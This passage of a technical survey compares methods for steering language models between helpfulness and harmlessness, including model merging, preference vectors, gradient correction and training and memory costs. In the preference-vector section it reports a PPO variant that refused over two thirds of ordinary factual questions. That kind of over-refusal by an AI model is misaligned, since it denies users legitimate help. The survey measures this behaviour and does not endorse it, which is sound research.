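| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 3.51, 8.09 | 3.45, 7.84 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 5.09, 10.86 | 5.14, 10.81 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 6.81, 12.42 | 7.14, 12.48 | −1.81 |

The merged model has the higher weighted score at four of the five targets. At 0.3, it is better on both objectives. At the other three, it is better on the objective with more weight and worse on the other. These three results would not reverse unless a point on one objective's scale were worth more than ten times a point on the other's.

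Merging does not reliably reproduce direct training, as Tsoi and Dönmez conclude, but most of the differences are in merging's favor, probably because some of the directly trained models were poor. The model trained for a weight of 0.9 was less helpful and more harmful than the one trained for 0.8, which scored 5.80 and 11.76. The models for 0.1 and 0.7 also did worse on both objectives than a model trained for a neighbouring weight. With a single run per model, we can't tell whether the cause was bad luck or something systematic, but better directly trained models would probably have reduced merging's advantage.

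In seven of the ten comparisons, the merged model scored slightly worse than the average of its two neighbours, by up to 0.41. An operator could have obtained about the same scores by sending each prompt to one of the neighbours at random, although that requires keeping both models available. Connectivity therefore fails here by a small amount, unless the shortfalls are noise.

Part of the shortfall could come from the way the adapters were averaged. Because Tsoi and Dönmez average A and B separately, the update to the base model at the midpoint is

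¼(B1A1 + B1A2 + B2A1 + B2A2)

instead of the average of the two updates, ½(B1A1 + B2A2). The difference is small if the two A matrices are nearly the same. The study also tested merging only at midpoints and only between neighbours, so it doesn't show how well a merge of the two single-objective models would have done.

### Preference vectors

A weighted average can only reach models between the experts. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add changes to a base model instead. For each objective, they train one model with DPO on recorded comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. This gives, for example, a helpful model and an unhelpful one. The difference between their parameters is the preference vector, and the final model is

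θ = θ_base + a1(θ1⁺ − θ1⁻) + a2(θ2⁺ − θ2⁻),

where θ1⁺ and θ1⁻ are the models trained for and against the first objective.

The coefficients a1 and a2 are both 1 by default and do not have to sum to 1. A user can increase both at once or make one negative, so they are not a weighting in the usual sense. No single specialist corresponds to a given pair of coefficients, and Liang and colleagues did not train specialists for different weightings. Their experiments therefore compare preference vectors with other methods but don't measure the gap between preference vectors and a specialist.

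The main results for Llama-3.1-8B are as follows. The last column is the share of ordinary factual questions that the model refused to answer.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup (PPO) | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors (DPO) | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors (PPO) | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

The standard DPO version was a little more helpful than the soup, much less harmless according to the reward model, and less likely to refuse ordinary questions. In a small human evaluation that ranked four methods, preference vectors won 78% of the pairwise comparisons on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, while rewarded soups won 38% and 59%. But the soup's experts were trained with PPO, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the merging method from that of the training algorithm. When both methods used PPO, preference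 vectors scored higher on helpfulness and harmlessness but refused more than two thirds of the ordinary questions, so the high harmlessness score is a poor guide to how useful the model is.

Distance from the base model may explain some of this. An equal soup adds half of each expert's change to the base model. Preference vectors add the whole change and also subtract the opposite model's change. When Liang and colleagues left out the opposite models, the DPO version's scores on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness. They take this as evidence that the opposite models contribute useful information. However, the cosine similarity between the changes for and against helpfulness was −0.71, so if both had the same length, the full vector would be about 1.85 times as long as the positive part alone. The opposite models might therefore help mainly by making the change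 larger. Scaling the positive part up to the full vector's length would test this.

Subtraction also seems to work better with DPO than with PPO. Across three random seeds, the DPO helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.999. With PPO, the changes toward helpfulness had a similarity of 0.925, but the preference vectors had a similarity of only 0.257. The PPO models trained for and against helpfulness had probably moved in largely the same direction, so subtracting one from the other removed the shared part and left mostly random variation.

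A developer can add another objective by training one more pair of models, without changing the existing vectors. On Llama-3.2-3B, Liang and colleagues added vectors for psychologically supportive responses and for honesty. Helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67, but all four scores remained higher than the base model's.

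## Interference between objectives

When Liang and colleagues added preference vectors for two more objectives, their model became less helpful and less harmless. Researchers usually call such a loss interference. The word covers at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A larger network, for example, won't help much if training rarely sampled the weighting a user asks for.

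### Four causes of a shortfall

The simplest cause is competition between the objectives. No response to the hunting question can be both a full list of animals and a refusal, so any model set to equal weights has to give up something. Competition therefore lowers scores at mixed weightings for specialists and steerable models alike, without creating a gap between them. Comparing a steerable model at 50/50 with an expert trained for helpfulness alone measures the effect of this competition along with any performance lost to steerability.

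Objectives can interfere during training when their gradients oppose each other. A gradient lists how much to change each parameter to raise a score as fast as possible. If two gradients point partly in opposite directions, an update that raises one score can lower the other, even when other parameter values would score well on both. This can also happen when training a specialist for a mixed weighting. A steerable model has an additional difficulty, since one update may train it for 90% helpfulness and the next for 90% harmlessness, using the same parameters.

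The network may also have too few parameters, since a steerable model has to learn a range of ways of answering and when to use each, while a specialist has to learn only one. Finally, training may sample some weightings so rarely that the model never learns them properly, as MAESTRO's sampling ablation suggests.

| Cause | Affects specialists? | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
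| Competing objectives | Yes | Train good specialists at mixed weightings | They also score below the single-objective specialists on each objective |
| Opposing gradients | Partly | Fine-tune the steerable model to copy the specialists' responses at each weighting | The same network now matches the specialists |
| Too few parameters | Less | Enlarge the steerable model and the specialists equally | The gap shrinks, and the smaller network could not copy the specialists |
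| Rarely seen weightings | No | Sample those weightings more often, with the same number of updates | The gap shrinks at those weightings |

The copying experiment is needed because a larger network often learns more from the same number of updates, so a gap that shrinks with size could come from slow training rather than too few parameters. If the small network can copy all the specialists, it had enough parameters, and the gap came from how it was trained. Both the original run and the copying run should sample the weightings evenly. Otherwise, the experiment can't separate the effect of opposing gradients from that of poor sampling.

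### Predicting which objectives compete

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a developer can recognize competing objectives before training. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives and measured a conflict rate and a correlation for each pair. The conflict rate is the share of recorded response pairs in which the response that is better on one objective is worse on the other. The correlation is between the scores that the reference model's own responses receive on the two objectives.

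They then trained MODPO models at five or six weightings per pair and counted the weightings at which both scores beat the reference model's. Four of the objectives come from HelpSteer, a dataset rated by humans, and three from UltraFeedback, which was rated by GPT-4. The table lists verbosity twice because they trained once for longer responses and once for shorter ones.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings where both improved |
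|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0 of 6 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0 of 5 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 of 5 |

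On HelpSteer, where the measurements worked fairly well, correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weighting. The model with a weight of only 0.1 on helpfulness scored highest on both (0.702 for helpfulness and 0.706 for correctness), while the model with a weight of 0.8 scored 0.668 and 0.674. A user who turned up helpfulness would have received a slightly less helpful model, so there is no point in offering that choice.

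Concision traded off against helpfulness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, responses averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 for helpfulness, below the reference model's 0.621. At a weight of 0.8, they averaged 217 words and scored 0.696. The conflict rate predicted this trade-off, but the weakly positive correlation did not.

The count in the last column probably leaves out small gains. At a weight of 0.4, the concision model averaged 84 words against the reference model's 202 and scored 0.007 higher for helpfulness, but much of the difference in length was repeated text. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed repetition, the concision model averaged 52 words against the reference model's 88 and scored 0.008 lower for helpfulness.

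On UltraFeedback, the second score fell at every weighting for all three objectives, although high correlations and modest conflict rates had suggested that both scores would rise. The trained models had become extremely long-winded. Some averaged about 970 words per response, compared with 234 for the reference model, and more than 95% of their responses repeated a four-word sequence. Suppressing repetition cut the average length by 59% and raised helpfulness by 0.14 and the second score by 0.13. The same change shortened HelpSteer responses by 49% but barely changed their scores.

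With repetition suppressed, the honesty and instruction-following models beat the reference model on both scores at every weighting, as predicted. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, so it may compete with helpfulness after all. Tsoi and Dönmez caution that suppressing repetition changes a response's content as well as its length, and that the same reward model scored both versions. The trained models still wrote two to three times as much as the reference model, so length may be distorting these scores too.

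A further experiment has the same weakness. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the reward model for instruction-following on only the pairs where the two objectives disagreed. At the two lowest helpfulness weights, the resulting models showed something close to a trade-off, following instructions slightly better than the reference model but being slightly less helpful. Training on only the pairs where the objectives agreed gave the opposite pattern. But at those weights, responses averaged 212 and 270 words after training on the disagreeing pairs and 676 and 685 words after training on the agreeing pairs, so either conflict between the objectives or response length could explain the difference.

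*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) also varied the share of conflicting pairs, this time in the training data for merged DPO experts. At 90% conflict, the merged models' Pareto front came close to the scores of the model before alignment, probably because training two experts on the same responses with opposite labels moves their weights in nearly opposite directions, so averaging them cancels most of what the experts learned. Using a stronger base model didn't remove the effect. However, reducing the conflict in the data generally made the models less steerable, probably because the differences between the experts come from the pairs on which the objectives disagree.

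### When gradients oppose each other

Suppose that a model has two parameters and that its current gradients are (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. The cosine of the angle between them is

(4 × −1 + 1 × 1) / (√17 × √2) = −0.51,

and a negative cosine means that the gradients conflict. With equal weights, the update follows their average, (1.5, 1). To estimate its effect on a score, multiply the update by that score's gradient, entry by entry, and add up the results. A step of 0.1 raises helpfulness by about 0.70 and lowers harmlessness by 0.05.

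Gradient-correction methods change the direction of the update. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), removes from each the part that opposes the other before combining them. The min-norm method uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Unless its length is zero, moving in that direction improves every objective.

| Method | Direction of update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights in effect |
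|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.5, 1) | +0.70 | −0.05 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| PCGrad | (1.10, 1.84) | +0.63 | +0.07 | 0.32 and 0.68 |
| Min-norm | (0, 1) | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

The last column follows from *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), which proves that PCGrad amounts to rescaling each objective's loss at every step. In the example, PCGrad multiplies the helpfulness gradient by 1.18 and the harmlessness gradient by 2.5. That may be fine for a developer who only wants both scores to rise. In a steerable model, though, the user chooses the weighting, and this update changes a requested 50/50 to roughly 32/68.

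A negative cosine between gradients also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. In the quadratic example used for merged models, the best model for equal weights is at (0.8, 0.2), where the two rewards' gradients are (−1.6, −1.6) and (1.6, 1.6). These are opposite because no small change can improve one reward without lowering the other. The same is true at the best model for any mixed weighting, so a well-trained specialist also has strongly conflicting gradients.

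This causes a problem for PCGrad. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization* proves that, with two objectives, PCGrad stops wherever the cosine between their gradients is −1. In the quadratic example, it could stop at the best model for a 70/30 weighting even if the user had asked for 50/50, whereas ordinary training on the weighted sum would continue. The score at equal weights would then be −0.90 instead of −0.80.

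According to *Gradient Surgery*, opposing gradients do the most harm when they also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high. In the example, the helpfulness gradient is almost three times as long as the harmlessness gradient, so it dominates the average. With high curvature, a step improves one objective less, and worsens the other more, than expected from the gradients. Standardizing the rewards can reduce the difference in size, and taking smaller steps reduces the effect of curvature. Both are worth trying before a more complicated method.

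### Gradient correction and tuned weights

*Gradient Surgery* reported substantial gains in supervised tasks and in reinforcement learning, but later comparisons were less favorable. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies in which fixed weights matched or beat the specialized methods once experimenters tuned the weights or added standard regularization. Much of the earlier advantage may therefore have come from weak baselines, a common problem in comparisons between steerable models and models trained for one fixed weighting.

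A developer who only wants good scores on several tasks can search for the fixed weights that work best, but the user of a steerable model supplies the weights. Its developer can tune only other settings, such as the learning rate, the scale of each reward and how often each weighting is used in training. The earlier comparisons therefore show that simple training can be competitive, but not that it serves every requested weighting well.

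Some methods for language models try to correct the gradients while respecting the user's request. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports more balanced updates and a better front with P-GAPO, a variant that includes the user's preference when it combines the gradients. In MOC, He and colleagues apply the min-norm method to two terms, the weighted reward and MOC's penalty. The requested weights stay inside the first term, so the correction changes only how much that term counts relative to the penalty. MOC's lead over fixed-weight specialists is not good evidence for the gradient correction itself, because that comparison is flawed.

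### Tests of capacity

The clearest experiments on capacity use models trained on many languages. The input states the target language, and a sentence can have a good translation in both Spanish and French, so the two tasks don't conflict in the way that refusing a request conflicts with answering it in detail. If a shared model does worse than a single-language one, the cause must be its training or its size. The stated language also works much like a weighting in a prompt.

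*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) compared models that translate only between English and one other language with models also trained on other language pairs, at four sizes from 11 million to about 700 million parameters. In one setting, English–Spanish had 15 million sentence pairs and made up 20% of the data. The 11-million and 44-million-parameter models showed severe interference, the 176-million-parameter model showed none, and the largest model translated Spanish better when it was also trained on the other languages.

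They also separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. A model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish examples showed much the same pattern of interference as one with a quarter of the parameters and a quarter of the examples. Interference therefore depended on the amount of data relative to the model's size. The number of other languages made little difference when the total amount of data in those languages stayed the same.

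Performance also depended on how often each language was sampled during training. Shaham and colleagues drew each language in proportion to its number of examples raised to the power 1/T, where T is a constant. Their data had 332 times as many examples for Czech as for Gujarati, so Czech is drawn 332 times as often at T = 1, but only about three times as often at T = 5, a common choice in earlier work. For the two larger models, T values of 1 or 2 were often better for both common and rare languages. Shaham and colleagues suggest that poor sampling may explain some earlier reports of severe interference. A developer of a steerable model could similarly train too much or too little on rare weightings.

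Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost of adding languages across 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss for each language with

L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N here is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The positive exponent on K in the second term means that more languages need more parameters. The negative one in the third means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model learns something from the others.

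By this formula, serving four times as many languages equally well takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need four times the parameters and text. The single model uses about 3.8 times the original training compute, so it saves little compute but a lot of storage.

Whether languages helped each other also depended on the pair. Languages that shared a script interfered with each other less on average, and a language that helped another did not necessarily benefit in return. The same could be true of objectives, in which case an experiment that measures only how harmlessness training affects helpfulness would miss how helpfulness training affects harmlessness.

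These results give some reason to doubt that capacity is the main limit for the steerable models tested so far. The small translation models had to learn several languages from tens of millions of examples, while a steerable 7-billion-parameter language model starts with most of its abilities and learns to adjust them. Small adapters could still limit performance, and the copying experiment would test this directly. Translation is also an imperfect comparison, because two weightings can require very different answers to the same question even when the prompts differ by only a few tokens.

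### Hollow fronts

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure on the helpfulness and harmlessness task. The optimization gap arises when conflicting gradients fragment the model's behavior across weightings. The geometric gap arises when part of the Pareto front is hollow, so no weighted sum of the objectives selects the outcomes there. The paper finds that fixing only one gap is not enough in its setting, and tests a method aimed at both.

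Suppose three possible outcomes score (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1) on two objectives. All three are on the Pareto front, but no weighting selects the compromise, because its weighted score is always 0.45 and one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. On a graph, outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and whatever the slope, the line through the best outcome lies beyond the compromise.

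A specialist trained on the weighted sum would also miss the compromise, so comparing a steerable model with such specialists cannot reveal the geometric gap. Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall from a target, as HoE's routers do, is one way to reach the compromise. With a target of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for either extreme and 0.275 for the compromise. A model trained this way could give the user a better balance and still score lower than the specialist on the weighted sum.

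Hu and colleagues connect hollow fronts to capacity in a simple linear network that predicts several quantities from the same input. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach its best performance on every task at once, and the front is a single point. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and the front can consist of several surfaces that meet in valleys. Balanced solutions lie in these valleys, and training on a weighted sum does not find them.

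In one experiment, a model with a single shared unit predicted the forces at three joints of a robot arm. Across 100,000 random weightings, nearly all the solutions favored one or two of the joints, while two min-norm methods found balanced solutions. This is an advantage over even perfectly tuned weights, but the supporting theory covers only linear networks whose shared layer has either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks.

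Randomizing between responses helps, as it did in the hunting example. Picking each extreme half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. Hu and colleagues show that allowing such random choices between networks removes the hollows, so every outcome on the front is optimal for some weighted sum. If a language model could represent every possible mixture of responses, its front of average scores would have no hollows either. But a real network may be unable to represent the mixture, or training may not find it. And even when the average score improves, a user who wanted a moderate answer would get one extreme or the other.

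The shape of the front also matters if the user sets a degree of inequality aversion instead of a weighting. Suppose the objectives are the average scores u1 and u2 of two groups, and the system should maximize the welfare function u1^(1−ε)/(1−ε) + u2^(1−ε)/(1−ε), with logarithms replacing the powers when ε = 1. At ε = 0 only the total counts, and as ε grows the worse-off group counts for more. This function is concave, so if the set of achievable outcomes is convex, the best outcome is also optimal for some linear weighting, with weights proportional to u1^(−ε) and u2^(−ε). These weights depend on the scores at the best outcome, which are unknown in advance. On the front (u1/2)² + u2² = 1, for example, the weight on the second group is 0.50 at ε = 0, 0.67 at ε = 1 and 0.72 at ε = 2, and it approaches 0.80 as ε grows. A different front would give different weights. If a model already responds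 well to weightings, a developer can find the right one without further training by testing several and comparing welfare. If the front is straight, many outcomes tie at that weighting and training may return the wrong one. If the front curves inward, the best outcome may be out of reach of every linear weighting unless the system can randomize.

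## Training cost

A developer who wants to serve many weightings can train a specialist for each, merge experts trained on single objectives, or train one preference-conditioned model. If training one specialist takes compute C, training N takes NC. Merging takes about MC for M objectives, because it needs one expert per objective and averaging them takes almost no compute. A preference-conditioned model takes kC, where k is the ratio of its training compute to a specialist's. The developer's plans determine M and N, but k has to be measured by experiment.

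Training a conditioned model takes less compute than training N specialists when k is less than N, and less than training M experts to merge when k is less than M. With two objectives and a k of 2.2, a conditioned model takes less compute than three specialists but slightly more than two experts. The formula compares only compute, so the option that uses less may still score worse.

### Measured GPU hours

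Lee and colleagues report how many GPU hours each method took to train in their BeaverTails experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Llama-2-7B on Nvidia A100 chips, so one GPU hour is one A100 running for an hour. Each of the eleven specialists took 9.27 hours, and the last column uses that time as its unit.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Cost in specialist runs |
|---|---|---|---|
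| Specialists for eleven weightings | 11 | 101.94 | 11.00 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 2.20 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 2.17 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | at least 2.03 |
| Rewarded soup | 2 | 18.53 | 2.00 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 0.97 |

The two older conditioned methods, Panacea and Rewards-in-Context, each take about 2.2 times as much compute to train as one specialist model. They use less compute than separate specialists once three or more weightings are needed, and 80% less at eleven. With only two objectives, they use slightly more compute than merging, so they need better results to be preferable to it. MAESTRO takes about as much compute as one specialist, so it saves compute from the second weighting on.

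That low k largely reflects the choice to train MAESTRO for one epoch, while Panacea and Rewards-in-Context use more epochs or extra training stages. One epoch may be too short, because Lee and colleagues find signs in their analysis of the KL penalty that the model had not fully learned to respond to the weighting within its training budget. A longer run might improve this response but would raise k.

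The 3% difference in training compute is weak evidence that MAESTRO needs less than a single specialist. For every 64 responses it trains on, MAESTRO generates another eight to update its distribution over weightings, so it should need slightly more compute. Shorter responses or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference. The rewarded soup's 18.53 hours also equal two elevenths of the specialists' 101.94 hours, to the last printed digit. Separate runs are unlikely to match that closely, so at least one of these totals is probably a multiple of a single measurement.

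The table comes from the developers of the method that used the least compute. They chose the length of the MAESTRO run and had to write their own version of Panacea. The figure for Rewards-in-Context, which begins with 20,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, may also be a little high. The reinforcement learning methods start from a model that has had 20,000 such steps too, but a developer runs those steps once and can reuse the resulting model in every run. If the table counts this stage only for Rewards-in-Context, it overstates k.

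*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method uses only about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. The figure in the table above is 20%. The two need not conflict, because the percentage is k/N, which falls as the comparison includes more specialists. With a k of 2.17, it is 43% for five specialists, 20% for eleven and 10% for 22.

### How long a steerable model has to train

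Karouzos and Aletras count runs and generated responses instead of hours.

| Method | Training runs | Responses generated | Weightings served |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | any |
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | any |
| Merging | 2 | 64,000 | any |
| HoE (routed adapters) | 3 | 96,000 | any |
| Specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 5 |

By this count, k is necessarily 1 for both conditioned methods, because every run lasts 500 updates of 64 responses. The number of responses is also only a rough measure of compute. A model that learns to refuse writes a sentence or two, while a helpful one may write up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, so two runs with the same count can take quite different amounts of time. HoE's third run trains only its small routers, but the whole model still has to generate the 32,000 responses.

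Comparing methods on the same training budget shows which one performs best, but not how much training each one needs. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on this because they tracked their models over 90,000 training steps. The versions of CLP that blend all the parameters, or only the attention layers, were steerable after 10,000 steps. The prompt-conditioned model became steerable only at 60,000 steps, and at 90,000 it was still less steerable than the version of CLP that blends all the parameters. The version that blends only the final layer was also slow, and both slow methods trained more erratically.

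By this measure, stating the weighting in the prompt took about six times as much training as blending parameters. If a specialist also needed 10,000 steps, k would be about 1 for blending and 6 for prompting, and the break-even point would be two weightings for blending and seven for prompting. A step takes roughly the same compute with either method, since CLP builds the blend once and then generates from it as from an ordinary model.

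The factor of six probably doesn't apply to larger models. The model in this ablation had 220 million parameters, whereas MAESTRO got a wide front from prompts at a k of about 1, starting from a model with 7 billion parameters and a written description of each objective. But the ablation suggests why prompt conditioning gave narrow spans in the LambdaMix experiments. At 32,000 responses, the prompt-conditioned model may still have been at an early stage of learning to use the weighting. A longer run would show whether it catches up and how much compute that takes.

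"Steerable" here means that the outcomes are well spread on a plot, which is a weaker requirement than matching a specialist. In the three-reward experiment, CLP still scored lower than the single-objective models at the corners, where all the weight is on one reward. Matching them there would have taken a longer run, if more training could have been enough at all. The experiment had no specialists for mixed weightings, so it is unknown how much training CLP would need to match one there.

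The most useful k would be the amount of training needed to bring the gap to the specialist below some agreed size at every weighting, but none of these studies measures it. Measuring it would require a set of well-trained specialists and a conditioned model tested at regular intervals during training, which takes more compute than either alone. Until then, the values of k near 1 are best read as the amount of training the researchers used rather than the amount needed.

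### Cheaper specialists

The break-even point also depends on C. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues claimed that MODPO produces a front of models with a third of the compute of multi-objective reinforcement learning. Their measurements are for single models. On a safety task from BeaverTails, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. On a task requiring long answers based on encyclopedia passages, it took 9.4 and 34.0. Reinforcement learning therefore took about 3.5 times as many GPU hours, and the same ratio applies to a whole front if both methods train the same number of models.

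MODPO takes less compute to train because, like DPO, it doesn't generate responses during training. It also doesn't need the value network that PPO uses to predict the reward of an unfinished response. Some newer algorithms, including the GRPO used for LambdaMix, have no value network either, so MODPO may save less compute compared with them.

MODPO still needs one run per weighting, and its loss function shows why. Take a recorded pair in which labelers preferred response y1 to y2 on objective k. Let Δ be the amount by which log(π/π_ref) is higher for y1 than for y2, and let m be the weighted advantage of y1 on all the other objectives,

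m = sum over j ≠ k of w_j (r_j(y1) − r_j(y2)).

The loss for this pair is

−log σ((βΔ − m)/w_k).

Suppose that y1 is more helpful than the other response but scores 2 points lower for harmlessness. At equal weights, m (the harmlessness difference multiplied by its weight) is −1, and the model can reach a low loss without favoring y1 very strongly. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.8, m is only −0.4, and the model has to favor y1 more. Because the weights are built into the loss and are not an input to the model, each new weighting requires another training run, although the developer can reuse the reward models for the other objectives.

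Zhou and colleagues trained six models for the safety task, which took about 24 GPU hours in total with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning. In their tests, the MODPO fronts were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning. If MODPO reduces the compute for each specialist from C to C/3.5, and the conditioned model still trains by PPO and takes kC, the conditioned model uses less compute than N specialists only when N exceeds 3.5k. That requires at least four weightings if k is 1 and eight if k is 2.2, so an operator who needs five settings might well do better with specialists.

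Merging also takes less compute when the experts are trained with DPO. Two experts would take about 0.6C, and the four models behind a pair of preference vectors about 1.2C, if each run uses as little compute as a MODPO run. On the safety task, though, MODPO's models clearly outperformed a merge of two DPO experts, so part of the saving came with lower scores.

### Costs outside the tables

All these methods need a way to score every objective. Lee and colleagues used ready-made reward models, so their table does not include the cost of building them. Specialists and steerable models can share the same reward models, so this cost does not change the break-even point, but it reduces the relative saving. If training the reward models had taken a hypothetical 50 GPU hours, the totals would be 59 hours for MAESTRO and 152 for eleven specialists. The saving would drop from 91% to 61%, before counting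 any payment to the people who label comparisons.

Running the reward models also takes compute, and they can be larger than the model being trained. Wang and colleagues used 770-million-parameter reward models to train most of their 220-million-parameter policies, and 11-billion-parameter reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. Each response from an expert trained for merging needs a score only on that expert's objective, while each response from a conditioned model needs a score on all M objectives. M experts and one conditioned model therefore need the same total number of scores if every run uses the same number of responses. In the LambdaMix experiments, either approach would need 64,000 scores. When k is 1, conditioning requires less generation and fewer updates than merging, but the same amount of scoring.

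**Tuning.** Published costs usually cover the final run and not the attempts before it. Suppose that a conditioned model needs t trial runs before the final one, and that s trial runs are enough to find settings that work for all the specialists. Conditioning then pays when

N > k(1 + t) − s.

Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates, three sampling distributions and two KL coefficients when they attempted to reproduce MO-ODPO. Running all 18 combinations would take more compute than training eleven specialists, even if each run took no more than training one specialist. Finding a good main weight for Bone Soups also takes a lot of compute. In the same study, its front collapsed at some values, including the 0.6 that its developers recommend. Trying three values would take at least 56 GPU hours, about as much as training six specialists.

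MAESTRO avoids the search for a sampling distribution but has its own settings. Lee and colleagues tripled one of these, the speed at which the distribution changes, when they went from two objectives to three. In their tests, results changed little with another setting, the sharpness of the comparison between responses, so it may not need a search.

The need to tune the weighting can also favor steerable models. Wang and colleagues point out that developers of ordinary models often need several expensive runs to find a good weighting. N should then include every weighting they try, even if they release only one model, so trying five takes 5C. A developer could instead train a conditioned model, pick the best weighting by moving the control, and train a single specialist for it. This takes (k + 1)C, or 3.2C when k is 2.2. The specialist may behave a little differently from the conditioned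 model at the same weighting, so the developer might need a second try at choosing it.

A steerable model needs only one training run, but it has to be tested at several weightings. Karouzos and Aletras evaluated LambdaMix at eleven weightings on 1,354 safety prompts, which takes 14,894 responses, nearly half as many as the training run. Testing the five specialists takes 6,770. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, the same test would take 89,364 responses, almost three times as many as the training run. A test response takes less compute than a training response because no update follows it, but it would cost more if human raters scored it.

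An operator can't safely skip most of these tests. A user who turns down the weight on harmlessness may get more harmful answers. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings before deployment and restricting them where necessary. Offering five fixed settings instead of a continuous control would require less testing, but it would remove much of the reason for having a steerable model.

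Adding a third objective increases the number of weightings, in steps of 0.1, from 11 to 66. The existing specialists still cover the 11 weightings that give the new objective no weight. Training the other 55 takes about 510 GPU hours at the per-model rate in the table. Merging needs one more expert, which takes about 9 GPU hours to train.

Adding an objective to a conditioned model normally means retraining it on all its objectives together. LambdaMix could keep its old adapters and add another, but the old ones were trained as a pair and may not blend well with a new one. For a developer who starts with two objectives and adds three more one at a time, merging takes 5C in total. Training a conditioned model from scratch each time takes 4kC, which is 4C if k is 1 and 8.8C if k is 2.2, assuming k stays the same as objectives are added. Continuing from the previous model could reduce the total.

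MAESTRO transferred to a pair of objectives it had not been trained on, so developers might be able to skip the extra training. However, both pairs that Lee and colleagues used included helpfulness, so each test paired one new objective with a familiar one. A developer would still need a reward model or human ratings for the new objective to check whether the transfer had worked.

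## Memory and serving cost

After training, an operator has to keep the models in GPU memory and run one of them for every request. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. Eleven full specialists take 154 GB, which needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, while a single steerable model of that size leaves most of one GPU free. The steerable model saves this much memory only if every specialist is a full copy.

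### Full copies and adapters

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes the alternative, in which N specialists share one base model and each adds only a small adapter. In Karouzos and Aletras's experiments with a 9-billion-parameter model, the base takes 18 GB and a specialist's adapter, with 6.6 million parameters, takes 13 MB.

| Specialists | Full copies | One base model with adapters |
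|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 GB | 18.1 GB |
| 11 | 198 GB | 18.1 GB |
| 66 | 1,188 GB | 18.9 GB |
| 1,001 | 18,018 GB | 31.2 GB |

The last row covers five objectives, with weights in steps of 0.1. All 1,001 adapters together take about 13 GB, less than a second copy of the base model. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a working system that serves 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on a single A100 GPU. Full copies of those 25 models would have taken 350 GB.

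Memory is therefore a weak argument against specialists trained as adapters. The argument from training compute still holds, because each adapter needs its own run, and an operator would run out of training budget long before running out of memory. Lee and colleagues measured 9.27 GPU hours for one 7-billion-parameter specialist, so training 1,001 of them would take about 9,300 GPU hours.

These memory figures assume small adapters. Karouzos and Aletras use rank 8 and adapt only some of the layers. At rank 64, the same layers would need 106 MB per specialist, and 1,001 specialists would no longer fit on one 80 GB GPU. The figures also assume that adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that they do. If an objective needed full fine-tuning, each of its specialists would take 14 GB.

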